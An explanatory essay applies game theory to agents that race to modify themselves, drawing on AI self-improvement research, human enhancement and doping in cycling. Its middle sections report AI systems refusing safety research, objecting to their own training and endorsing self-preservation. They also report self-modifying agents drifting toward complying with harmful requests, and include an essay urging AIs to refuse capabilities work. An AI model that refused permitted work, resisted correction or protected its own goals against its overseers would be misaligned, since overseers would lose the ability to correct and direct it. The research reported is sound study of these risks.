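# Competitive pressure to self-modify: why agents change themselves faster than they want to, and how they could agree to slow down

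## What does it mean to change oneself faster than one would like?

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own abilities, design or values, or to those of the successor that will act for it. The agent may be a person who undergoes a medical procedure, an AI system that rewrites its own code, or a company whose AI helps to build the next AI. Each can choose how fast to change, but when agents compete, the benefit of a given speed depends partly on how fast the others change. An agent's preferred rate is the speed it would choose if all its rivals had to change at the same speed. Its racing rate is the speed it chooses when its rivals are free to choose theirs. An agent changes itself faster than it would like when its racing rate is higher than its preferred rate. *Collective Action Problems*, in the AI Safety Book, describes the general case, in which agents who act rationally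 and in their own interest together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

The human version can be ordinary. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), the economist Robert Frank retells a newspaper report about a thirteen-year-old in Illinois who was nicknamed Rabbit for her slight overbite and begged her parents to send her to an orthodontist. Frank observes that crooked teeth did not mark social position in Adam Smith's day, because even rich children had no access to cosmetic dentistry. Once enough families straighten their children's teeth, an overbite that nobody used to notice starts to count against a child.

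*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example of an AI system that changes itself. The program starts with a single coding agent, a language model with a command line and a file editor. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature it lacks and writes that feature into its own code. The program then scores the new version on a coding benchmark and, if that version can still edit code, adds it to an archive from which it picks agents to modify next. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. The gains came from better tools and working procedures around the language model, which itself stayed the same. In a later design, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can also draw on another lineage's attempt at the same task when it edits itself.

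Among AI developers, one example is Google DeepMind, with its AlphaEvolve system. AlphaEvolve combines code written by a language model with automatic scoring and evolutionary search. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that its reported uses include improving algorithms and infrastructure for training AI. The self-modifying agent here is the company, which uses its present AI to change how it makes the next one.

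### Payoffs that cancel

This section uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for an agent, counting everything the agent cares about. An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on another's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

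A positional payoff is a benefit that depends on being ahead of others, so it disappears when everyone advances equally. Frank's standard example is the job interview. If some candidates wear custom-tailored suits, the others make a worse impression and have reason to spend more too. Once everyone has done so, each candidate's chance of getting the job is the same as before.

Frank argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) that an arms race also requires some goods to be more positional than others, meaning that their value depends more on what other people have. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they would rather have four weeks of holiday where others get six than two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore more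 positional than leisure, and people end up with too much house and too little time off. If the two were equally positional, there would be no arms race, because the penalty for falling behind in one would offset the attraction of getting ahead in the other. For self-modification, the condition is that the gains from speed are more positional than its costs, such as side effects that hurt just as much when rivals suffer them too.

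Not every economist accepts this use of the word "externality". In Conversable Economist's *Robert Frank on Context Externalities and Positional Goods* (2012), the blogger is "queasy" about applying it to social pressures, because it implies a market failure that a tax could correct. Frank answers that envy is a small part of the problem, since many tangible rewards depend on rank. For example, a family that does not keep up with local spending on housing sends its children to a below-average school. His answer applies well to companies competing for customers, but less well to teeth.

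### Two agents, two speeds

Suppose two agents each decide how many major changes a year to make to themselves. Call their speeds r₁ and r₂. The first agent's payoff is

a(r₁ − r₂) − (c/2)(r₁ − r∗)²

and the second agent's is the mirror image. The first term is positional: each unit of lead is worth a, and each unit of lag costs a. The second term is the cost to the agent of departing from r∗, and it grows with the square of the departure, at a steepness set by c. Under a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competitor, the speeds are equal and the first term vanishes. Only the cost is left, and it is smallest at r∗, which makes r∗ the preferred rate.

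Without a rule, an agent weighs the gain from a little more speed against the loss. The gain is a per unit of extra speed, and the loss is c(r₁ − r∗) per unit, which is zero at r∗ and rises steadily above it. The agent speeds up until the two are equal, at r∗ + a/c. This speed does not depend on the rival's, so it is the best choice whatever the rival does.

For example, if r∗ = 2, a = 3 and c = 1, both agents would like to move at 2, but both move at 5. Neither gets ahead of the other, and each one's payoff is ½ × 3² = 4.5 lower than if both had moved at 2. The table gives the payoffs when each agent can pick either speed, with the first agent's payoff first.

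| | Second agent at 2 | Second agent at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent at 2** | 0, 0 | −9, 4.5 |
| **First agent at 5** | 4.5, −9 | −4.5, −4.5 |

An agent that speeds up alone from the top left cell gains a lead of 3, which adds 9 to its payoff, but it loses 4.5 by speeding up. An agent that slows down alone from the bottom right cell avoids that loss of 4.5 but falls behind by 3, which lowers its payoff by 9. Slowing down while rivals remain free to continue is called unilateral restraint, and here it doubles the agent's loss from 4.5 to 9.

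Each agent's excess speed is a/c and its loss is a²/2c, so if a lead becomes twice as valuable, the agents move at 8 instead of 5 and their losses quadruple, from 4.5 to 18. Even a looser common limit of 3 leaves each agent only 0.5 below its ideal, which recovers 4 of the 4.5 points. It is also easier to keep than a limit of 2, because an agent that secretly goes back to 5 gains only 2 instead of 4.5.

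This analysis assumes that each further unit of lead is worth as much as the last. It also leaves out shared hazard, the risk of disaster that one agent's speed creates for all agents.

### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

The table is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by four payoffs, ordered T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In the speed example they are 4.5, 0, −4.5 and −9.

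If R is instead larger than T, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's fable of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the stag.

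The speed example becomes a stag hunt if a lead over a slow rival brings fewer points than an agent loses by speeding up to get it. Suppose a lead of three units brings only 3 points instead of 9, while a lag of three units still loses 9. Speeding past a slow rival then yields 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is worse than the 0 from staying slow alongside it. Each agent now does best to stay slow if the other does, so two agents that trust each other need no enforcement. But they need a good deal of trust, because with these numbers an agent should stay slow only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same.

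So the same observed race can have two different causes. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the standard remedies, and argues that AI development meets all of them. One condition is that each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. This condition separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, and whether AI development meets it depends on what developers stand to gain from passing a slower rival. The fact that developers are racing isn't enough to show that the condition holds, because players in a stag hunt also race when they fear that others will.

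### Hockey helmets and the common-rule test

The general form of the problem goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on hockey players. They still played without helmets after a stick had injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. Some thought helmets would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One called it foolish not to wear a helmet and said that he did not "because the other guys don't". If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Green's teammate Don Awrey told the magazine that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Awrey still played without one in Boston's televised games.

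Schelling then worked out what happens when many people face the same either-or choice and each choice affects everyone else. An especially important quantity is the smallest number of people who gain by holding back together even though the rest carry on. If the speed example is extended to ten agents, each measuring its lead against the average of the other nine, that number is six. Six agents that hold back end up at −4 each, compared with −4.5 in a general race, while the four that keep racing get 1.5 each at the others' expense. If only five hold back, they end up at −5 each. Schelling also distinguished improvements that are self-enforcing once everyone expects them, as in the stag hunt, from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each agent's choice conditional on everyone else's. The paper also touches on the design of successors. If parents could choose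 a child's sex, all might want a balanced population while each preferred a boy, and Schelling suggested that a good remedy would be not to have the choice.

One can test for a coordination failure by comparing the rate at which agents change themselves under competition with the rate the same agents would accept as a common rule. Hockey players' choices about helmets allow a similar comparison. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring them.

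A fast rate passes the test, and is not a coordination failure, if the agents would also accept it as a rule. Suppose each unit of speed in the example were worth 3 points regardless of what the rival did. Both agents would again move at 5, but a rule holding both to 2 would now cut each agent's payoff from 10.5 to 6, so both would vote against it. Measuring only the speeds would not distinguish the two cases.

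Schelling's paper points to two limits of the test. It covers only the competitors' preferences, and Schelling warned that people who organise restraint among themselves may be racketeers or would-be monopolists. Two companies that both want a slower pace could be saving themselves effort in a way that harms their customers, and two that are happy with a fast pace could be endangering everyone else. A rule can also change the payoffs. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet the league requires. What agents do while they are free to choose is therefore a poor guide to how they would feel under a rule.

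### The choice alters the chooser

Self-modification differs from most arms races because the agent that changes is also the one that will judge the next change. A player who takes off a helmet, by contrast, is the same player next season and can still vote for a helmet rule.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that became more compliant with harmful requests, though nobody had set out to make it so. The agent worked through software tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while the underlying model stayed the same. Before this, it refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in a test of risky code. When it could see its saved strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

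A follow-up, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues' *SEABench* (2026), compared personal-assistant agents that could revise their instructions, memory or tools with twins that could not. The updating agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, against 35.7% for the twins, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, all of which the twins passed. Ordinary use would produce a smaller safety gap, because the researchers searched for sequences of tasks in which the updating agent failed and its twin did not. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the failure rates were 32% and 24%. Both experiments measured behaviour, and an agent that handles a request differently has not necessarily come to want something different. The change in behaviour still matters for competition, because in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine the modified agent proposes the next modification. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful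 behaviour in their agents, but they warned that if the benchmark misses properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They also prevented the agents from changing the rules for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting agents modify the mechanism that generates their improvements.

In the worked example, r∗ stayed at 2. Suppose instead that a year at speed 5 raises r∗ to 5 for both agents. By their new standard they lose nothing at that speed, but the next equilibrium is 5 + 3 = 8, where each loses 18 points a year by their original standard. Whether competition really shifts values in this way (value drift) is an empirical question. The same problem can arise without a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle of Derek Parfit's, developed by Warren Quinn, about a person attached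 to a device that delivers electric current. Each day for ten years, the person may turn it up by one imperceptible step and collect a thousand dollars. Every step looks worth taking, but at the end the person would give up all the money to return to the first setting. The encyclopedia treats the person's successive selves as the players in a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

Parfit's sufferer still minds the pain, but an agent whose standards have shifted along with its speed may have no complaint. The common-rule test therefore has to specify when the agents vote. Before the race, both agents in the example would accept a limit of 2, but a year later they might both vote for 5. The earlier vote is the one that shows whether they changed faster than they wanted to, because the race had not yet influenced it.

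## Why would an agent want to limit how fast it changes?

The two agents in the worked example simply preferred to make 2 changes a year, fewer than the 5 they made when racing. A real agent needs a reason to prefer a slower rate. The most general one is that if it changes itself, it may stop working towards what it now wants.

### Two opposing drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why such systems would also be careful. A more efficient algorithm helps a system for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting harm by its present standards. For example, an agent that loves books might pick up an arsonist's goal of burning them. Omohundro concluded that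 a system would study its own workings in detail before changing them and would try to state its goals explicitly so that later versions could preserve them. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for retaliation to deter attackers.

These two drives together can produce a preferred rate. Suppose each change brings an agent 2 points of benefit, but hurrying leaves less time to check it. At r changes a year, each change does r/2 points of damage to the agent's present goals. Leaving rivals aside, the agent's yearly payoff is

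2r − r²/2 = 2 − ½(r − 2)²

which is highest at r = 2. Apart from the constant, this is the cost curve of the worked example, with r∗ = 2 and c = 1. Below 2, another change is worth more than the extra damage, and above 2 it is worth less.

### Which agents protect their goals

Not every agent preserves its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled an agent that chooses both an action in the world and a change to itself at each step. It can change its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, or its utility function, which scores outcomes between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects in future, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

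Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a constant score per step is worth ten times that score in total. Suppose also that the agent's normal play earns 0.6 per step by its original utility function, and that its play would earn only 0.1 by the same function once it no longer cared about winning.

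| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified one | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not realise that the change would affect its play, so it may ruin itself by accident.

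The paper proves that every later version of a realistic agent will act as well, by the agent's original utility function, as the first version would have. If a possible successor would choose worse in some situation that might arise, the agent expects less utility from adopting it than from staying as it is, so it does not adopt it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same decisions.

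But an agent that protects its goals in this way will also resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong ones. If they meant it to learn better goals over time, it will want to modify itself to stop learning them.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent that knew this could reject the harmful changes and make all the good ones at once, so it would have no reason to go slowly. Goal preservation therefore gives an agent a reason to go slowly only if it is unsure what its changes will do and needs time to learn more.

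### Small losses and a fixed stopping point

Uncertain agents will make mistakes, and even small ones compound. If each upgrade keeps 99% of an agent's values, n upgrades keep 0.99ⁿ of them, or about 61% after 50 upgrades and about 37% after 100. In the worked example, an agent makes 50 upgrades in 25 years at the preferred rate of 2 a year, and in 10 years at the racing rate of 5.

Going slowly only postpones this loss unless the agent uses the extra time to make each upgrade safer. If better checking raises the share kept after each upgrade from 99% to 99.9%, about 95% remains after 50 upgrades. This calculation ignores that some losses might cancel out, and that an agent that has already drifted may be less worried about drifting further.

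Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with an imaginary Gandhi, who refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He is then offered the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He is offered more of these pills on the same terms and decides that he can safely take five.

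But when Gandhi considers the sixth pill, he is only 95% as reluctant to kill as he was originally. He cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. If every version of him accepts becoming 5% more murderous, he eventually takes enough pills to become a killer. The final Gandhi may not regret this, unlike the person in the electric-current puzzle.

Gandhi could refuse even the first pill, but he would give up a million dollars to avoid a barely noticeable change. Alexander suggests fixing a stopping point in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend matters because, once the pills have changed him, Gandhi will want to raise the limit to ten. An AI system that could edit its own promises would also need something outside itself to enforce them.

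This remedy limits how far Gandhi changes, but he could still take all five pills in an afternoon. A limit on speed makes more sense when he does not know how strong the pills are. Waiting between pills would let him, or a friend who had taken none, see what each one did before he took the next.

### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. The new AI may have different goals, and it will be better at pursuing them. Salib uses this argument from goal preservation to question a common forecast about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Many accounts assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

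An agent may be at risk from its successor even if it gives the successor a copy of its own goal. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, and it builds a stronger AI with the same rule. The successor gets credit only for its own clips, so it gains by taking its maker's steel to make more.

An AI's goals may not carry over even if it retrains itself or trains a successor with the same objective function, the formula that rewards a system during training. This is because training can instil a goal that only correlates with the rewarded one. For example, an AI rewarded for making clips might come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor would make more clips, but its maker would consider it a failure. Salib cites a real system that researchers trained to open locked chests in a setting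 where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI can read its objective function, but its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret fully. Editing itself in small steps would not necessarily be safer than building a successor. Salib points out that if the AI's goals shifted along the way, the new version would not want to go back, because it would protect the new goals.

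Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making it share the AI's goals). An AI that recognises the risk before it can align successors will wait until it can, while one that learns alignment first never needs to pause. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each ability seems to require more than the one before. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

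David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues, partly to future AI systems, that they would be building their own replacements by doing this research. Manheim concedes that a company could punish an AI that refused, or keep trying until it got one that complied, so agents may not have a choice about how fast they change.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how models released in 2025 behave, from tests that put four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and sometimes objected to taking part in their own training. They said they objected because people should approve and oversee such work, which is a different reason from fearing a successor's goals. The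 overall refusal rate was no different when the research was on the model itself than when it was on another model. GPT-5 showed no similar refusals.

Some of the Claude models' other objections were closer to Salib's argument. The models often described self-preservation in certain circumstances as valid and worth keeping. When working alone, however, they sometimes gave in after two or three automatic reminders to continue. The experiment shows that models can object to changing AI systems, but it provides little evidence that they object because of a calculation about their successors.

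### Cheap checks and indifferent agents

Salib's argument would be much weaker if an AI could easily check its successors. One commenter on Manheim's essay expects this to be fairly easy for an AI that matches the best human researchers, because it could experiment with copies of its own program and of the process that produced it, or choose better training material for itself. Salib replies that if aligning a successor were easier than improving AI, people would probably soon manage it too.

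Better tools for checking changes raise the preferred rate, but they do not remove the pressure to exceed it. Suppose the tools halve the damage from hurrying, so that the payoff without rivals becomes 2r − r²/4. The preferred rate doubles from 2 to 4. In competition, one more change is still worth 5 points, 2 directly and 3 from the lead, so each agent speeds up until one more change also does 5 points of damage. That now happens at 10 changes a year instead of 5. The loss from racing doubles from 4.5 to 9, and both agents end up worse off than before the tools improved. This would not happen if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, held both to a speed they were happy with.

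An AI might also not care what its successor wants. A commenter on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* imagines one that wants to maximise the intelligence in the universe, and so would build a smarter successor even if it knew the successor would destroy it. A hedonistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe wouldn't object either, provided its future self was satisfied. Such agents don't want to go slower, so a fast pace is not a coordination failure for them.

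Agents that change themselves carefully are still affected by how fast others change. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with any goal. If even a few do so without checking, the careful ones must keep up or fall behind. The commenter who expects safe self-improvement to be easy accepts that it would be somewhat slower. A careful AI would need an early lead of perhaps a few months, or a pact that its rivals would also improve themselves only carefully.

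### Identity and time to adjust

People have some of the same reasons for caution, and others that concern staying the same person. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He worries, among other things, that someone who changed that much might lose the links to their earlier life that make them the same person.

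This cannot be an argument against all change, since most forty-year-olds have different values from those they had at ten, and few regret it. But they had thirty years to try new interests, drop some and keep up old friendships. Someone who changed as much in a week would have had no chance to reject any of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Growing Up Is Hard* (2009) gives a more practical reason for caution. The parts of the human brain evolved to work together, so strengthening one may disrupt the others. Someone who makes one change and waits is more likely to find the cause of a problem than someone who makes ten changes at once.

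Thinking faster might itself change a person. Salib considers a digital copy of a human brain running at very high speed. Even if nobody edited its values, it would solve problems differently, weigh its time differently and find the slow physical world hard to deal with.

### Why a rational agent might accept drift

The realistic agent rejects every change it expects to harm its goals. But even a rational agent can drift against its will, because some side effects, like the coding agent's growing compliance with harmful requests, come as a surprise. Looking for such effects takes time, and AI developers must also rely on safety research that lags behind capability, but rivals may not wait for either.

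A rational agent may accept drift even when it foresees it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that an agent will accept a change to its goals if the alternative is worse for its current goals. For example, a defeated military system would rather accept a change that preserves some of its goals than be destroyed.

Competing agents can face the same choice even if neither is defeated. Suppose two agents each want to shape the future by their present values, and neither values what the other would do with it. Each agent's payoff is its percentage of influence multiplied by the share of its original values it keeps. If both upgrade slowly, they keep all their values and split the influence equally, so each gets 50. If both race through 50 hurried upgrades, they still split the influence equally but keep only 61% of their values, so each gets about 30. If one races alone and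 wins 90% of the influence, it gets about 54 and the slow agent gets 10.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both agents care only about their original values. Each does better by racing, whether or not the other races, because drifting a little hurts it less than losing a lot of influence. If racing alone won only 80% of the influence, the racer would get about 48, less than the 50 it would get by staying slow too, and the game would be a stag hunt.

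## Do people already face this pressure with drugs, training and genetic selection?

People already change themselves or their children to compete, and sport, law firms and fertility medicine offer some evidence of how they respond when rivals do the same. How strong the pressure is depends partly on whether an enhancement helps its user at other people's expense.

### Height, health and the mixed cases

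Being taller helps a basketball player only relative to other players. If every player grew five centimetres, nobody would find it easier to shoot over an opponent. Exam rank is even more strictly relative, because only one candidate can come first. Resistance to disease, by contrast, benefits a person however many others are immune. Someone who can't catch measles also protects neighbours by not passing it on.

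Most real enhancements have both competitive and non-competitive benefits. A better memory helps a student beat classmates to a fixed number of university places, but it also helps a doctor make fewer mistakes. In the worked example, suppose each change a year now brings an agent 1 point whatever its rival does, in addition to the 3 points from the lead. The preferred rate rises from 2 to 3 and the racing rate from 5 to 6, so racing still leaves each agent 4.5 points worse off. People can therefore benefit a lot from an enhancement and still take it further than they would like.

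If an agent's changes help its rivals, agents change themselves too slowly. Suppose a lead is worth nothing, but each change brings 1 point to the agent and 1 to its rival. Each agent left to itself makes 3 changes a year, though both would prefer a rule requiring at least 4, much as a school requires vaccinations.

### The doping game

Sport is the best-documented case of the positional kind. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) credits Gunnar Breivik with first describing doping as a prisoner's dilemma, in 1987, and sets out a simple version. Two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth a. Each secretly decides whether to take a drug that guarantees victory over a clean rival. If both take it or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. Testers catch a doper with probability r, and *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen,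 Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) defines c as the doper's loss from being caught.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, exposure carries a penalty of 200, and testers catch one doper in ten. The expected punishment, rc, is then 20. The table lists the first athlete's payoff first.

| | Second athlete clean | Second athlete doped |
|---|---|---|
| **First athlete clean** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **First athlete doped** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

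Doping adds 50 to an athlete's expected winnings whatever the rival does. It turns an even chance into a certain win against a clean rival, and a certain loss into an even chance against a doped one. Both athletes therefore dope if half the prize exceeds the expected punishment, or a > 2rc. In this example, they stop once testing catches more than 25% of dopers. Below that, stricter testing only makes them worse off, because they keep doping and are punished more often. If the prize doubles, testing has to catch more than half of dopers to stop them.

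Oddly, punishment is the only thing athletes lose in this version when everyone dopes. Without tests, two doped athletes would get 50 each, the same as two clean ones, so neither would have a reason to want a ban. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) includes a loss that dopers bear even if nobody catches them, such as from damage to their health or a dislike of cheating. If this loss is 15 points, two doped athletes do worse than two clean ones even without tests. The detection rate needed to stop doping also falls from 25% to 17.5%.

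Berentsen also shows that the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the athletes are evenly matched. Suppose the favourite would win 70% of clean races, the sport has no tests, and doping's drawbacks outweigh any gain of less than 48 percentage points in the chance of winning. Doping gains the favourite 30 points against a clean underdog, which is too little to justify it, but 70 against a doped one. It gains the underdog 70 points against a clean favourite and 30 against a doped one. The favourite therefore wants to match the underdog's choice, while the underdog wants to do the opposite of the favourite, so neither can settle on one choice. In equilibrium the favourite dopes 55% of the time and the underdog 45%. The favourite then wins only about 65% of races, despite being more likely to dope.

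Making the drug available lowers the favourite's expected payoff from 70 to 38.5 and the underdog's from 30 to 13.5. Berentsen proves that the possibility of doping never makes either athlete in the model better off, so both would accept an effective and costless ban.

Chwang makes the corresponding argument about real athletes in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*. Each athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope, but would prefer a ban for everyone to permission for everyone, because widespread doping improves performances without changing who wins. But athletes have not always welcomed enforcement. After the first drug tests at the Tour de France, in 1966, five-time winner Jacques Anquetil led a protest that stopped the race the next day. An athlete can want a ban and still resent being tested, or doubt that the tests will catch anyone else.

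Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, finds that a sense of fair play can also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in the table above, an athlete who dopes against a clean rival feels guilt that subtracts 40 points from the payoff. Doping alone then yields 40 instead of 80, less than the 50 each athlete gets when both race clean. But an athlete who expects the rival to dope still does better by doping. With these numbers, staying clean makes sense only for an athlete who is at least 75% sure that the rival is clean too.

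Haugen argues that training within the rules creates the same dilemma, as do better diets, coaches and running shoes. Each takes money or effort, and each improves an athlete's chance of a large prize only until rivals copy it. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor guide to what a sport should forbid, since spectators may enjoy the effort that exhausts the athletes. Haugen also thinks the dilemma is less common in ordinary business, because it arises only when the gain is more than twice the cost, and competition usually keeps profits well below that.

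### How much testing would be enough?

*The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* says that deterring doping requires athletes to believe they have at least a 30% chance of being punished. The review also reports an estimate that uncovering every case would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete a year, which it considers unaffordable and ethically questionable. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a simulation study, assumes that a regular test exposes a doped athlete 20% of the time. Two such tests would expose 36% of doped athletes if the results were independent, but they may not be, since an athlete who knows how to avoid one test can often avoid the next.

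Many professional cyclists used the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) in the 1990s, when the chance of detection was close to zero. EPO makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Estimates of how much it improves performance range from 10% to 15%. The International Cycling Union, the sport's governing body, banned EPO in 1991 but did not begin testing for it until 2001. One 1994 report estimated that 60% to 80% of professional riders in Italy used it, and some riders later thought the true figure was above 90%.

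Riders described this pressure to the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which investigated doping in the sport. In a typical story, a gifted amateur turned professional and found that riders he used to match were now much faster. He soon learned that they were doping, and had to choose between doping too and falling out of the sport. The few who refused and left tended to have an alternative, such as a university degree. No one forced the others to take EPO, but because their rivals took it, they could no longer have the clean career they would have preferred.

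### A cap on the blood

The union could not test for EPO, but it could measure one of the drug's effects. In January 1997 it introduced a limit on haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. Any man above 50%, or woman above 47%, had to stop racing for about two weeks. *The Health Tests*, on the website of the union's former president Hein Verbruggen, defends the rule as an interim health measure. The rule also helped the union decide which riders to test for drugs.

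Riders had good reason to want a limit. EPO thickens the blood, especially in a dehydrated rider, and the press had linked it to the deaths of 18 European cyclists in the late 1980s. According to testimony to the commission, the union, which governed the sport, first proposed a limit of 53%, and the riders asked for 50%. If so, the riders wanted a stricter rule for everyone than the union did, while most of them were probably using the drug.

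But many riders responded by raising their levels to the limit. A rider whose natural level was between 43% and 45% told the commission that he checked his blood in a centrifuge after taking EPO, to make sure he stayed below 50%. Others diluted their blood with salt water. One former rider said his colleagues saw the rule as permission to use EPO, and anyone who had not used it before certainly started then.

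The cap probably still saved lives, since one Tour winner's haematocrit had reportedly reached 64% in the years before it. It also removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the finish, as *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* recounts. But it treated riders unequally, because someone with a natural level of 42% could add eight percentage points, while someone at 49% could add only one. It could also exclude clean athletes. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers had natural levels above 51%.

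### The biological passport

The athlete biological passport, which cycling adopted in 2008, compares each rider's test results with his or her own past results. The software starts with a normal range for people of the same sex, age group, ancestry and type of sport, and allows for time spent at altitude. After every test, it adjusts the range to fit that athlete. For example, if a man's haemoglobin is usually around 145 grams per litre, the software might flag a result of 168, even though that is below the old limit of 175 for all men.

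The software also uses the share of young red cells. EPO raises this share while an athlete is taking it, but after a blood transfusion the body makes fewer new cells. High haemoglobin with few young cells is therefore a sign of a transfusion. When a result falls outside the range that the software predicts with 99% probability, three experts look for innocent explanations, such as illness or altitude training, before deciding whether it suggests doping.

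Before the passport, the authorities had convicted only three riders of blood doping. In its first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or related drugs, 20 of them in tests prompted by an abnormal blood profile. The passport helped testers catch more riders, but these figures don't measure how many still escaped.

The *2015 CIRC-Report* page quotes the commission's findings that riders adapted again by micro-dosing, which means taking small, controlled amounts that keep their blood values steady. The general view was that doping had become either less common or less effective. Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping* also reports that doping brought smaller gains than before the passport, but notes that nobody knew how many riders still cheated. Even if the number of dopers stays the same, smaller gains mean that a clean rider has less to lose by refusing.

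Dragčević and colleagues explain that some micro-dosing will get through because blood values vary naturally, and a range wide enough to avoid flagging clean athletes also leaves room for small doses. The passport also limits departures from a baseline, not speed itself. A rider who was already doping at the first test, or who changed slowly enough afterwards, could in principle make an artificial level look normal.

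### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, had no ban on performance-enhancing drugs. They offered $250,000 for winning an event and a further $1 million for beating a world record. The organisers reported that 38 of the 42 competitors had taken normally banned substances, such as testosterone, under medical supervision over eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*).

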